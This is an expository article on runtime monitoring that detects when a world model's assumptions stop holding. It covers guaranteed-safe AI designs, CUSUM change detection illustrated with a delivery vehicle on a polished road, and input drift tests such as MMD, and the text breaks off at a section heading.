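# Detecting when the world has left a world model's domain of validity

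## What is a model's domain of validity, and how can the world leave it?

A world model is a mathematical or learned description of how an environment responds to a system's actions. Engineers use world models to predict what a robot, a power grid or a vehicle will do, and sometimes to prove that it will do no harm. Every model leaves things out, so it is accurate enough for its stated use only under certain conditions, which make up its domain of validity.

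How accurate a model must be depends on its use. A braking model that is off by 10% may be useless for ruling out a collision but will do for planning a timetable. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* includes this idea in its principles for AI oversight, which say that the duty to validate a model of any class begins once its inferences move physical equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification.

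Conditions also change after testing ends. Roads wear, sensors age and people pick up new habits. Engineers therefore add monitors, which are procedures that run while the system is in use and raise an alarm when evidence suggests that the model no longer holds.

### Guarantees with an "if" in front

Any safety guarantee drawn from a model depends on the model describing the world correctly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of AI designs that makes this condition explicit. Each design has three parts. The world model describes how the AI's outputs would affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a proof, relative to the world model, that the AI meets the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. Even if a computer has checked every line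 of the proof, a vehicle controlled by the AI can still hit someone if the real vehicle or road differs from the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and require the world model to represent its own domain of applicability, since designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time. The relevant parts of the model should be "auditable or monitorable at run time". Their sketch of an autonomous vehicle includes monitors that check whether the assumptions about operating conditions still hold. If they do not, a backup system takes over, with a smaller safety specification and weaker assumptions about the road. They also tell designers to assume that distribution shift, a change in the probabilities with which data arise, will occur. The system itself will cause some of this shift. Human drivers, for instance, may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used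 to them.

In response to the objection that the world is too complicated to model this well, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. That seems right, but nobody can write down a hazard that nobody thought of. A model can represent uncertainty only about the variables it contains. As Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, better-calibrated probabilities will not add the missing hazard to the model. Much of the work of detecting such hazards is therefore left to the monitor.

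The balance has shifted further that way since 2024. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on this agenda. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained that ARIA had dropped a plan to pay for specialised AI systems because general frontier models were likely to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. Ammann set out the revised programme in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The revised programme keeps run-time monitoring, which checks incoming observations against the mathematical model.

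A small chance of model error at each step can greatly weaken a safety guarantee over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for a system that has been proved safe for n steps relative to its model. Suppose the probability that the model is wrong at any step, given that it was right at all earlier steps, is at most e. Multiplying the probabilities of it being right at each step shows that the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)^n. For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, 1,000 steps cover 100 seconds of driving. Keeping the guarantee at 99% over that time would require an e of about one in 100,000.

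The 37% is a lower bound, and the true figure may be much higher, because the model can be wrong without causing a crash. The multiplication requires e to limit the chance of error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If e is only an average rate, every run of 1,000 steps could contain exactly one error, and the lower bound would be zero.

The same arithmetic gives the value of detection. If a monitor catches 99 of every 100 departures in time, and the backup is safe, the effective e falls to 0.00001 and the floor rises back to 99%. The weak point is the original e, which engineers estimate from tests. Once the world leaves the test conditions, those tests no longer support the estimate.

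### Other things being equal

Philosophers of science call claims with this kind of hidden "if" *ceteris paribus* laws, meaning laws that hold "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes a comparative reading of the phrase, which requires other factors to keep the same values, from an exclusive reading, which requires disturbing factors to be absent. The law that planets follow ellipses is exclusive because it holds only if no appreciable force besides the sun's acts on them. An extra force would make the law false even if that force were constant. An exclusive law is definite if someone can list everything it excludes, and indefinite otherwise. "Birds can fly" is indefinite because no finite list covers its exceptions.

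Laws with indefinite exception clauses face a dilemma. They are false without the clause, but with an open-ended one, such as "unless something interferes", they risk having no content. Safety claims have the same problem. "This vehicle stops within ten metres" is false on ice, but adding "unless something prevents it" makes the claim impossible to falsify, so it gives pedestrians no assurance. Engineers would like a definite clause in which they can measure every item while the vehicle is moving, but they usually have only a partial one.

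In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, Nancy Cartwright argues that regularities exist only where some arrangement produces them. She calls such an arrangement a "nomological machine". Its parts are fixed enough, their capacities stable enough, and its environment stable enough that running it repeatedly produces regular behaviour. It must also be shielded from outside influences. For example, two bodies trace Kepler's ellipse only if no other massive body is near. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity, suspected that they had described the planet's surroundings wrongly, and found Neptune. Their evidence was a residual, the difference between what the model predicted and what they measured. They could tell from the residual that something was wrong, but they needed further reasoning to find the cause, and the same is true of residuals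 detected by a monitor.

### A delivery vehicle on a worn road

In an invented example, a fleet of automatic delivery vehicles drives through a town at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Engineers have proved that a vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle if its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s² or more and its sensors report the obstacle in time. Ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance at speed v and braking deceleration B is v²/2B, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. Each vehicle always keeps 10 m clear ahead of it.

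Over the months, the fleet's own tyres polish the road, and the available braking falls to 3 m/s². The vehicle now needs 100/6 = 16.7 m to stop, so it is still moving at 6.3 m/s when it reaches the obstacle at ten metres. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking is no longer true.

Losing grip is only one way the fleet can leave its model's domain of validity. Suppose the engineers tested the model only on asphalt between 5 and 30 °C, and then the first frost comes. Braking may be worse, or it may be fine. The model may still be accurate, but the engineers have no evidence that it is in these conditions.

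Polishing is different because it changes a parameter. The formula v²/2B still works with B = 3 instead of 5, and an engineer who learns the new value can restore the guarantee by lowering the speed.

If the mechanism itself changes, a new parameter value won't fix the model. On standing water, a tyre can ride up onto the film. Braking then depends heavily on speed, so no single value of B describes it. A new actor has a similar effect. If cyclists discover that the vehicles always give way and start cutting in front of them, the obstacle is no longer stationary and the proof no longer applies. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes much the same distinction when it classifies novelties for learning agents, separating changes in an object's intrinsic properties, such as its mass, from the arrival of a new object. The world can also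 leave a model's domain of validity while the physical surroundings stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a hospital robot that moves from working among staff to working among patients.

Faulty sensing differs from the other cases because the road stays the same and only the readings change. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in a vehicle's outward-looking sensors, includes ageing components and slow drift in calibration. Klymenko (2026) proves in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* that such faults can be impossible to tell from real change. A reading is the true value plus the sensor's bias plus noise, so subtracting 2 from either the true value or the bias gives the readings exactly the same probabilities.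 No test on that channel alone can tell the two apart better than chance. If the logged braking of a delivery vehicle falls from 5 to 3, the road may be polished or the accelerometer may be reading low.

Outside information can help distinguish a sensor fault from a real change in the process. A real process can change only so fast, so a faster jump suggests a sensor fault. When the drift is slow, its speed doesn't reveal the cause. In Klymenko's simulations of a tank and a heated vessel, the method detected 207 sensor drifts from one channel, but attributed only 2 to the sensor and 176 to real changes in the process. With a second channel that measured the rate of change, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly. Slow drift is therefore a problem for a fleet whose road wears away gradually, unless it has a second way to measure braking, such as stopping distances from a roadside camera. The second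 source must also be independent. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that monitors and planners may share sensors or clocks, and so fail together.

### Unfamiliar or wrong?

Engineers build different monitors to check whether a model is outside its tested conditions and whether its predictions are failing. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort the monitors for machine-learned components, such as one that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image, into three types. The first checks the operating conditions that the designers specified, the second flags inputs that differ from the training data, and the third is meant to flag inputs on which the component will actually fail. The first two detect unfamiliarity, but a network may handle unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. Guérin,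 Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had already argued that developers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they discard, and that a high score at spotting unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety.

The delivery fleet can produce both mismatches. On a frosty morning, a vehicle on rough new concrete is well outside the tested conditions, yet it stops in 9 m, as the proof guaranteed. On a dry afternoon at 20 °C, on the asphalt used in the engineers' trials, it meets every condition on their list but needs 16.7 m to stop.

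The second case seems less paradoxical if engineers add grip to the list, because the vehicle then counts as outside its domain. The change also alters the statistical label. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but their relation to outcomes stays the same, and concept shift when that relation changes. If the model takes grip as an input, polishing is a covariate shift. If it does not, the same inputs now lead to longer stops, and polishing is a concept shift. For the same road, both the label and whether the vehicle counts as outside its domain therefore depend on which variables the engineers included.

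A "no" to both questions is less reassuring than it sounds. A road that can supply 3 m/s² of braking can handle a gentle stop at 2 m/s², so a vehicle that brakes gently for months will match its predictions every time without gathering any evidence about the one assumption its proof depends on. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes prediction from assurance, the work of justifying confidence that a system stays safe when conditions change. Good everyday predictions can provide almost no such assurance.

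### How a monitor errs

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, define a monitor as a rule that outputs a 0 or a 1 after each observation, using only what has happened so far. A 1 is an alarm, and it is a false alarm if the model still describes the world. A missed change occurs when the model no longer describes the world but no alarm comes. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the change point (when the process generating the data changes) and the alarm.

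Researchers limit false alarms in different ways. Kurečka and colleagues cap the probability of ever raising one, over a run of any length. Others use the average time to a false alarm, or count false alarms, as Klymenko does. Klymenko's method caught 96.3% of 2,942 simulated events, with a median delay of 3 seconds and 0.22 false alarms an hour. With the same kinds of event added to recordings from real industrial sensors, it caught 80.8%, with 3.6 false alarms an hour. Detection and false-alarm rates need to be read together, because a monitor that raised alarms constantly would catch every event.

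A monitor can also miss a change because it tracks the wrong quantity. Kurečka and colleagues describe an agent that steps left or right along a row of cells. According to the model, the intended step succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Then a wind blows to the right, so that rightward steps succeed with probability 0.95 and leftward steps with probability 0.55. Both values are outside the model's range. Yet if the agent goes left and right equally often, its overall success rate is 0.75, the middle of that range. A monitor of the overall rate would not detect the change, however long it ran, but a monitor that tracked each direction separately would.

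Whether an alarm is false can depend on what the operator wants to know. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes an anomaly detector for robots and lists as a limitation that moving onto new but harmless terrain may set off the detector. That alarm is false if the operator is looking for broken robots, but correct if the operator wants to know whether the robot has left its reference conditions.

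Delay matters because a response takes time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers write down, for each assumption they monitor, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. For the delivery fleet, the assumption is braking of at least 5 m/s², and the signal is the deceleration measured in hard stops. The response could be to slow to 7.7 m/s, a speed from which a vehicle on the polished road can still stop within ten metres. The deadline is the next time the vehicle has to stop for an obstacle. If the alarm comes one second into an emergency stop, the vehicle is still moving at 7 m/s and has already used 8.5 of its ten metres.

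## How quickly can a change be detected?

The delay before an alarm depends on how much each measurement reveals about the change and on how many false alarms the operator will accept. Statisticians understand this trade-off best when the change is abrupt, with the data following one probability distribution before the change point and another after it. For example, a delivery vehicle loses grip suddenly when it turns from a sound street onto one that tyres have polished. The polishing itself is gradual, which makes it harder to detect.

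Suppose each vehicle has a sensor that estimates the available braking ten times a second from tyre slip. The readings average 5 m/s² on the sound street and 3 m/s² on the polished one. On both streets they follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m/s². A reading of 3 m/s² is common even on the sound street, so a monitor needs many readings to tell the two streets apart.

### Page's running total

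Walter Shewhart's control charts, which factories adopted before the Second World War, raise an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that these charts ignore earlier measurements and can be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of the evidence instead. Page's method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), has three steps.

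The first step scores each reading y by its log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁(y)/f₀(y)), where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities of readings before and after the change. The score is positive when the reading fits the changed world better than the old one, and negative when it fits worse. For the vehicle's sensor, the formula simplifies to (4 − y)/2, so a reading of 3 scores +0.5 and a reading of 5 scores −0.5.

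The second step adds the score to the running total S, with a floor at zero:

S = max(0, previous S + score)

Without the floor, months on good roads would push the total far below zero, and readings from a polished street would first have to bring it back up to zero. The third step raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. In the ten made-up readings below, the threshold is 3 and the vehicle enters the polished street just before the sixth reading.

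| Reading | Street | Braking estimate (m/s²) | Score | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | 6 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | sound | 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | sound | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | sound | 2 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | sound | 7 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | polished | 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | polished | 1 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | polished | 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | polished | 2 | +1.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | polished | 3 | +0.5 | 3.0 (alarm) |

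The low fourth reading doesn't trigger the alarm because the fifth cancels it. On the polished street, the high eighth reading reduces the total by only half a point, and the alarm sounds on the fifth reading after the change.

A threshold of 3 is far too low for real use. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computes how CUSUM performs on shifts of this kind, and its figures imply a false alarm about every 12 seconds at that threshold. Raising the average time between false alarms to one million readings, or 28 hours of driving, requires a threshold of about 12.

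CUSUM can detect changes too small to see in a plot of the data. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows a run in which the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation and CUSUM, with a threshold of 2, detects the shift after 60 samples. That run was lucky, since figures from Moustakides and colleagues give an average delay of about 245 samples at that threshold, with a false alarm roughly every 1,000 samples.

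### The shortest possible delay

For a given average time to false alarm, no monitor has the shortest average delay for every possible change point. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that Lorden dealt with this in 1971 by judging each monitor on its worst case. A monitor's average delay depends on when the change happens and on the readings before it, and the worst case is the combination that makes this average longest. By Lorden's criterion, the best monitor is the one with the shortest worst-case average delay among all those whose average time to false alarm is at least γ (gamma). For CUSUM, the worst history is any that leaves the total at zero when the change comes.

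Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest possible worst-case delay approaches 1 as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that, for any γ, no monitor held to the same γ has a smaller worst-case delay than a CUSUM whose threshold gives exactly that γ. Both results assume that the readings are independent and that the engineers know the distributions before and after the change.

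When false alarms are rare, the delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change:

D = ∫ f₁(y) ln(f₁(y)/f₀(y)) dy

D is the average score of a reading taken after the change. It is zero if the distributions before and after the change are identical, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. If the mean of Gaussian readings shifts by d standard deviations, D = d²/2.

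After the change, the total climbs by D per reading on average, so it takes about h/D readings to reach a threshold h. If nothing has changed, a test that multiplies the ratios f₁/f₀ together from a given reading onward has at most a 1/γ chance of ever reaching γ. With h = ln γ, CUSUM in effect starts a new test at every reading and raises an alarm when any of them reaches γ. Lorden showed that the average wait for a false alarm is then at least γ readings. The harder half of the proof shows that, as γ grows, no other monitor can improve on ln γ / D by any fixed percentage.

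### Twenty-eight metres

For an average time to false alarm of one million readings, ln γ is 13.8. The drop from 5 to 3 m/s² is one standard deviation, so D is 0.5 and the delay is about 28 readings, or 2.8 seconds. The vehicle travels 28 m in that time, nearly three times the stopping distance assumed in its safety proof.

Smaller shifts take much longer, because D depends on the square of the shift. The table gives delays in readings.

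| Shift (standard deviations) | D | Formula, γ = 10,000 | Computed, γ = 10,000 | Formula, γ = 1 million | Corrected, γ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18.4 | 14.8 | 28 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 73.7 | 48.6 | 110 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 | 2,760 | 1,500 |

The "computed" column comes from Moustakides and colleagues. The formula overstates these delays, by a large margin when the shift is small. The last column uses a correction by the statistician David Siegmund, which comes within 2% of all three computed values. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the delay, while the strict minimum is the delay CUSUM achieves. That minimum is about 24 m of driving on the polished street, and about 1.5 km for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

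False alarms can also be frequent even when they are one million readings apart on average. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the average wait is enough to estimate the risk over any period. Each vehicle has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in an eight-hour day, and a fleet of 100 vehicles has one about every 17 minutes. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms 100 times rarer adds about nine readings to the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift.

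Minimising the average delay may be the wrong goal for a vehicle that must detect a change by a deadline. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, instead maximise the probability of an alarm within a fixed number of readings after the change. Their monitor combines the evidence for every possible change point in a recent window and compares it with a boundary that varies with the monitor's state. If the deadline is one second, a CUSUM with a threshold of 12 would detect fewer than 3% of moves onto the polished street in time. A monitor built for the deadline can do better, but with this sensor and one false alarm per million readings, no monitor can guarantee more than about a one-in-seven chance of an alarm within that second.

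### If the time of the change has a known probability

Lorden's criterion requires no assumption about when the change will come. An earlier Bayesian approach by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev gives the change point a prior, a probability distribution chosen in advance. In the usual version, the change has the same small chance ρ (rho) of occurring at each reading. The monitor tracks the probability p that the change has already happened. Before each reading, p rises to p + (1 − p)ρ, and Bayes' rule then adjusts it for the reading's likelihood ratio. If ρ is 0.01 and the first reading is 3, p goes from 1% to about 1.6%. The monitor raises an alarm when p reaches a threshold.

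Shiryaev proved that this rule has the shortest average delay of any monitor that keeps the probability of a false alarm within the same limit. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that this probability is defined only if the change point has a distribution, so Lorden's theory uses the average time to a false alarm instead.

A vague prior on when a change will occur does little to shorten the delay. Xie and colleagues give the long-run delay as |ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|), where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm and ρ is the probability of a change at each reading. If a change comes once in a thousand readings on average, the prior adds 0.001 to the denominator. This cuts the delay by 0.2% for a shift of one standard deviation and by about a sixth for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. More precise knowledge of the timing helps more. In *Sequential change detection revisited*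 (2008), Moustakides suggests that a more accurate description of when a change can occur should allow faster detection than CUSUM. The delivery vehicle has some of this knowledge because its map shows where the road surface changes.

### When nobody knows what the change will look like

To use CUSUM, engineers must specify in advance what the distribution will be after the change. Suppose they tune it for a loss of 2 m/s², but the real loss is 1 m/s². The average score after the change is zero, so the total reaches a threshold of 12 only through random fluctuations. This takes about 170 readings, twice as many as with correct tuning. If the real loss is 0.2 m/s², the total tends to fall even after the change, and the alarm takes more than 100,000 readings, or about three hours of driving.

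The generalised likelihood ratio test avoids this by trying every possible change point and size of change, and using the combination that best fits the data. *Beyond boundaries* recounts Lorden's proof that this test also approaches the ln γ / D limit, whichever change occurs, for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. The test needs a higher threshold, because the best of many fits is more likely to look good by chance. By Lorden's bound, a test for any shift of at least half a standard deviation needs a threshold of about 18.8 instead of 13.8 to guarantee one million readings between false alarms, which would add about a third to the delay. The survey calls this bound usually too pessimistic, so the actual increase is probably smaller.

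If only a few changes are possible, the test is equivalent to running one CUSUM for each and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026). The vehicle could run three, for braking of 4, 3 and 2 m/s². For a continuous range of changes, there is usually no running total to update, so the computer has to go back over the old readings every time. Engineers therefore restrict the test to a window of recent readings, which saves computation but makes small shifts harder to find. If the mean has shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, 500 readings supply only 2.5 points of evidence on average, far short of the threshold of 13.8.

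Window-limited CUSUM, which needs less computation, estimates the change from the last w readings and uses the estimate to score the next one. According to *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026), it can approach the limit with much shorter windows than the generalised likelihood ratio test needs. But short windows give poor estimates, which lower the average score. For Gaussian readings whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, the average score is d²/2 − 1/(2w) once the window contains only readings from after the change, compared with d²/2 if the shift were known exactly. With w = 10, the average score for a one-standard-deviation shift is a tenth lower. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the average is positive only if w exceeds 100.

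*Quickest Change-point Detection in Generalized Linear Models with Variational Estimation* (Lee and Xie, 2026) analyses this loss for a wider class of models and calculates how estimation error lengthens the delay. For some of these models, its estimator can be more accurate than maximum likelihood over short windows, but maximum likelihood is better in the long run. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection* combines several window lengths and replaces the single estimate with a full predictive distribution for the next reading.

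### Uncertain baselines and correlated readings

Engineers may also be wrong about the distribution before the change. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) reports simulations of monitors that each took about 20 readings to detect that the mean of Gaussian readings had risen to 0. A CUSUM tuned for a starting mean of −1 standard deviation ran for about 118,000 readings between false alarms when the mean really was −1, but for only 125 when it was −0.5, which also counted as normal.

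Better tuning would not have helped much, because even the best possible monitor for a starting mean of −0.5 averaged only 233 readings between false alarms. A normal state is harder to distinguish from the alarm condition when the two are closer together. Mei's procedure, which allows for the whole range of starting means, averaged about 84,000 readings between false alarms at −1 and 206 at −0.5. Still, at ten readings a second, an engineer who trusted the wrong baseline would expect a false alarm about every three hours and get one every 12 seconds. The same mistake could happen with the delivery fleet, because sound streets differ in grip.

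Estimating the baseline from data helps only if the data come from normal conditions. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) cites earlier work in which naive estimates led to poor performance. It also describes an older remedy, the self-starting CUSUM, which works with an unknown baseline but still requires the form of the change to be specified in advance. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) allows the distributions before and after the change to be unknown if their means differ. Its method uses a generalised likelihood ratio and an initial window of readings from before the change. For the fleet, someone has to know that the road was sound while the vehicle collected those readings. Tests based on betting or conformal prediction can relax some of these assumptions further.

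Correlation between readings can delay detection even more. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes how the statistician Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's theory to dependent data in 1998. Lai's version scores each reading by how likely it was given all the earlier ones. If the average of these scores after the change settles at a value I, the limit becomes ln γ / I under some further conditions. The simple running total generally no longer works, so Lai used a sliding window.

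I can be far smaller than D when successive sensor errors are correlated. Suppose the noise in the vehicle's sensor changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive errors, and each error depends directly only on the one before. For a one-standard-deviation shift, I is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.026. The delay grows from 28 readings to about 525, and the vehicle travels about 525 m before the shift is detected. Reading the sensor more often helps little, because the extra readings mostly repeat the same noise.

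Engineers who do not know the exact likelihood ratio can approximate it. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) gives a factor that limits how much the approximation lengthens the detection delay, but only for independent readings.

### Choosing what to measure

Some monitors can choose what to measure. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, study one that can read only one of several data streams at a time, with no advance information about which streams a change will affect. The limit is then ln γ divided by the largest divergence among the affected streams. Their method treats each stream's score as a reward and chooses between streams with a bandit algorithm, which balances trying other streams against reading the best one so far. It restarts every W readings because otherwise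 it would settle on whichever stream scored highest before the change.

Huang and colleagues prove that the method reaches the limit as γ grows, provided that W also grows but much more slowly than ln γ. Since ln γ is only 13.8 when γ is one million readings, the proof is little guide to performance at realistic settings. Their simulations on synthetic data, in which the method consistently beat earlier ones, are better evidence for those settings.

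The delivery fleet could detect a loss of grip much sooner by choosing a better measurement, because gentle driving reveals little about grip. If a loss of grip shifts the reading from a hard test stop on an empty stretch of road by two standard deviations, D is 2 and about seven test stops are enough. A signal from gentle driving that shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation would take 1,500 readings or more. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about learning systems. They argue that a system that only does what it learned in a stable environment will not quickly detect that the environment has changed, so it has to explore on purpose.

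Test stops wear out tyres and delay the traffic behind, so a monitor should not make them too often. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) limits how often a monitor may use each of its experiments before a change. It also does not assume that the engineers know what the change will look like. The monitor is instead designed for the least favourable distribution, which is roughly the possible change that is hardest to tell from normal conditions, and it ranks its experiments by how well they would reveal that change. An experiment that detects ice very well may therefore rank below one that is better at detecting slight polishing.

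*FAST* (2026) addresses a related restriction, in which each observation is a whole curve but the monitor can measure only a few points on it. It also reviews an earlier method by Liang and colleagues for data that keep changing after the change point. The detection delay of that method also approaches a theoretical lower limit.

### What shortens the delay

Moustakides's theorem covers every rule that decides from the readings so far, so within its assumptions no algorithm can remove the delay. Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay, but by the formula, halving it from 28 readings to 14 requires cutting γ from one million to 1,000, and the vehicle would then raise a false alarm every 100 seconds.

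More informative measurements are a much better way to shorten the delay. Halving the sensor's noise turns the same loss of grip into a shift of two standard deviations, which quadruples D and cuts the delay to about seven readings. Four sensors as good as the original would do the same if their errors were independent. A better algorithm can also help if it extracts more information from data the vehicle already collects, such as camera images of the road surface, but it can't extract more than the data contain. Even with a seven-reading delay, the vehicle travels about 7 m on the polished street before the alarm.

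## What can incoming data show when outcomes are not yet known?

A delivery vehicle's stopping distance is known only once it stops, but its camera images, speed and temperature readings arrive constantly. Many other machine-learning systems also have to run without timely outcomes, which machine-learning papers call labels. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a doctor who acts on a predicted illness may change the outcome before anyone records it. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), practitioners who lack labels watch for drift in the inputs instead, although such drift correlates only weakly with actual performance loss.

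CUSUM is little help with camera images because nobody can write down their probability distribution before a change, let alone after it. Statisticians therefore compare samples directly.

### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. It can be run without specifying in advance how the inputs might have changed.

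One such test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a similarity score k, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both batches come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by noise, so the result is close to zero. If similarity averages 0.8 within each batch but only 0.5 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. To judge whether that is large, a computer pools the inputs, repeatedly splits them at random into two batches, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as high.

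Another approach is to train a "domain classifier" on half the data to tell old inputs from new, then test it on the other half. If it sorts 65 of 100 held-out inputs correctly, the old and new inputs almost certainly differ, since guessing would do that well less than once in 500 tries. The simpler Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one feature at a time by finding the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. With 32 features, each test needs a threshold 32 times stricter to keep the extra tests from producing extra false alarms.

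Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They altered the new images in ten ways, including added noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. They varied the share of images affected from 10% to 100%, gave each test between 10 and 10,000 new images, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. Most of the methods first compressed each image to a few numbers. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

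| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-by-feature tests on an image classifier's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Feature-by-feature tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on the output of an untrained compression network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best-performing method also needed the least extra computation, because anyone who runs an image classifier already has its class probabilities. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones, and with 10,000 images it still detected only 54% of small shifts. Compressing images can also hide a shift completely, since many different images map to the same few numbers. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct,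 but expect them to be rare without an adversary.

These tests are designed to be run once, on a single batch. A fleet that ran one every hour for eight hours, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

### Same inputs, different outcomes

No amount of data removes the main limit on tests of this kind. Suppose an input x and an outcome y behave as follows:

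- Before: x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and y = x.
- After: x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and y = 1 − x.

Suppose a model predicts y = x, and the relationship between x and y changes so that the model goes from always right to always wrong. The distribution of x stays the same, so a monitor that reads only x is no more likely to raise an alarm after the change than before it. No test on the inputs can detect this pure form of concept shift.

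Polishing has this effect if the delivery vehicle records only speed, temperature and location. If the worn road also looks shinier, a test on the camera images might detect the wear.

Extra assumptions can also help, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out. A common one is label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes but each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. In a flu season, for example, more patients have flu but its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If the share of patients it flags rises from 14% to 26%, we can calculate that the share who are sick has risen from 5% to 20%, without diagnosing anyone. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) builds an online monitor on this assumption. But the assumption would fail if a mutation changed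 the symptoms, and that failure can't always be detected from inputs alone.

Conversely, inputs can change without making a model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of rotating objects by angle, using one half-turn as old data and the other as new. Their tests detected the shift, but the image classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a shift between MNIST's official training and test images, which researchers had treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference was highly significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but by their own check it was harmless.

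Later papers criticize input tests mainly for raising false alarms. Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) write in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* that detectors using only inputs are prone to many false positives. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that the main alternative, tracking disagreement between models, also isn't guaranteed to avoid alarms on harmless shifts.

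### Inputs unlike any in training

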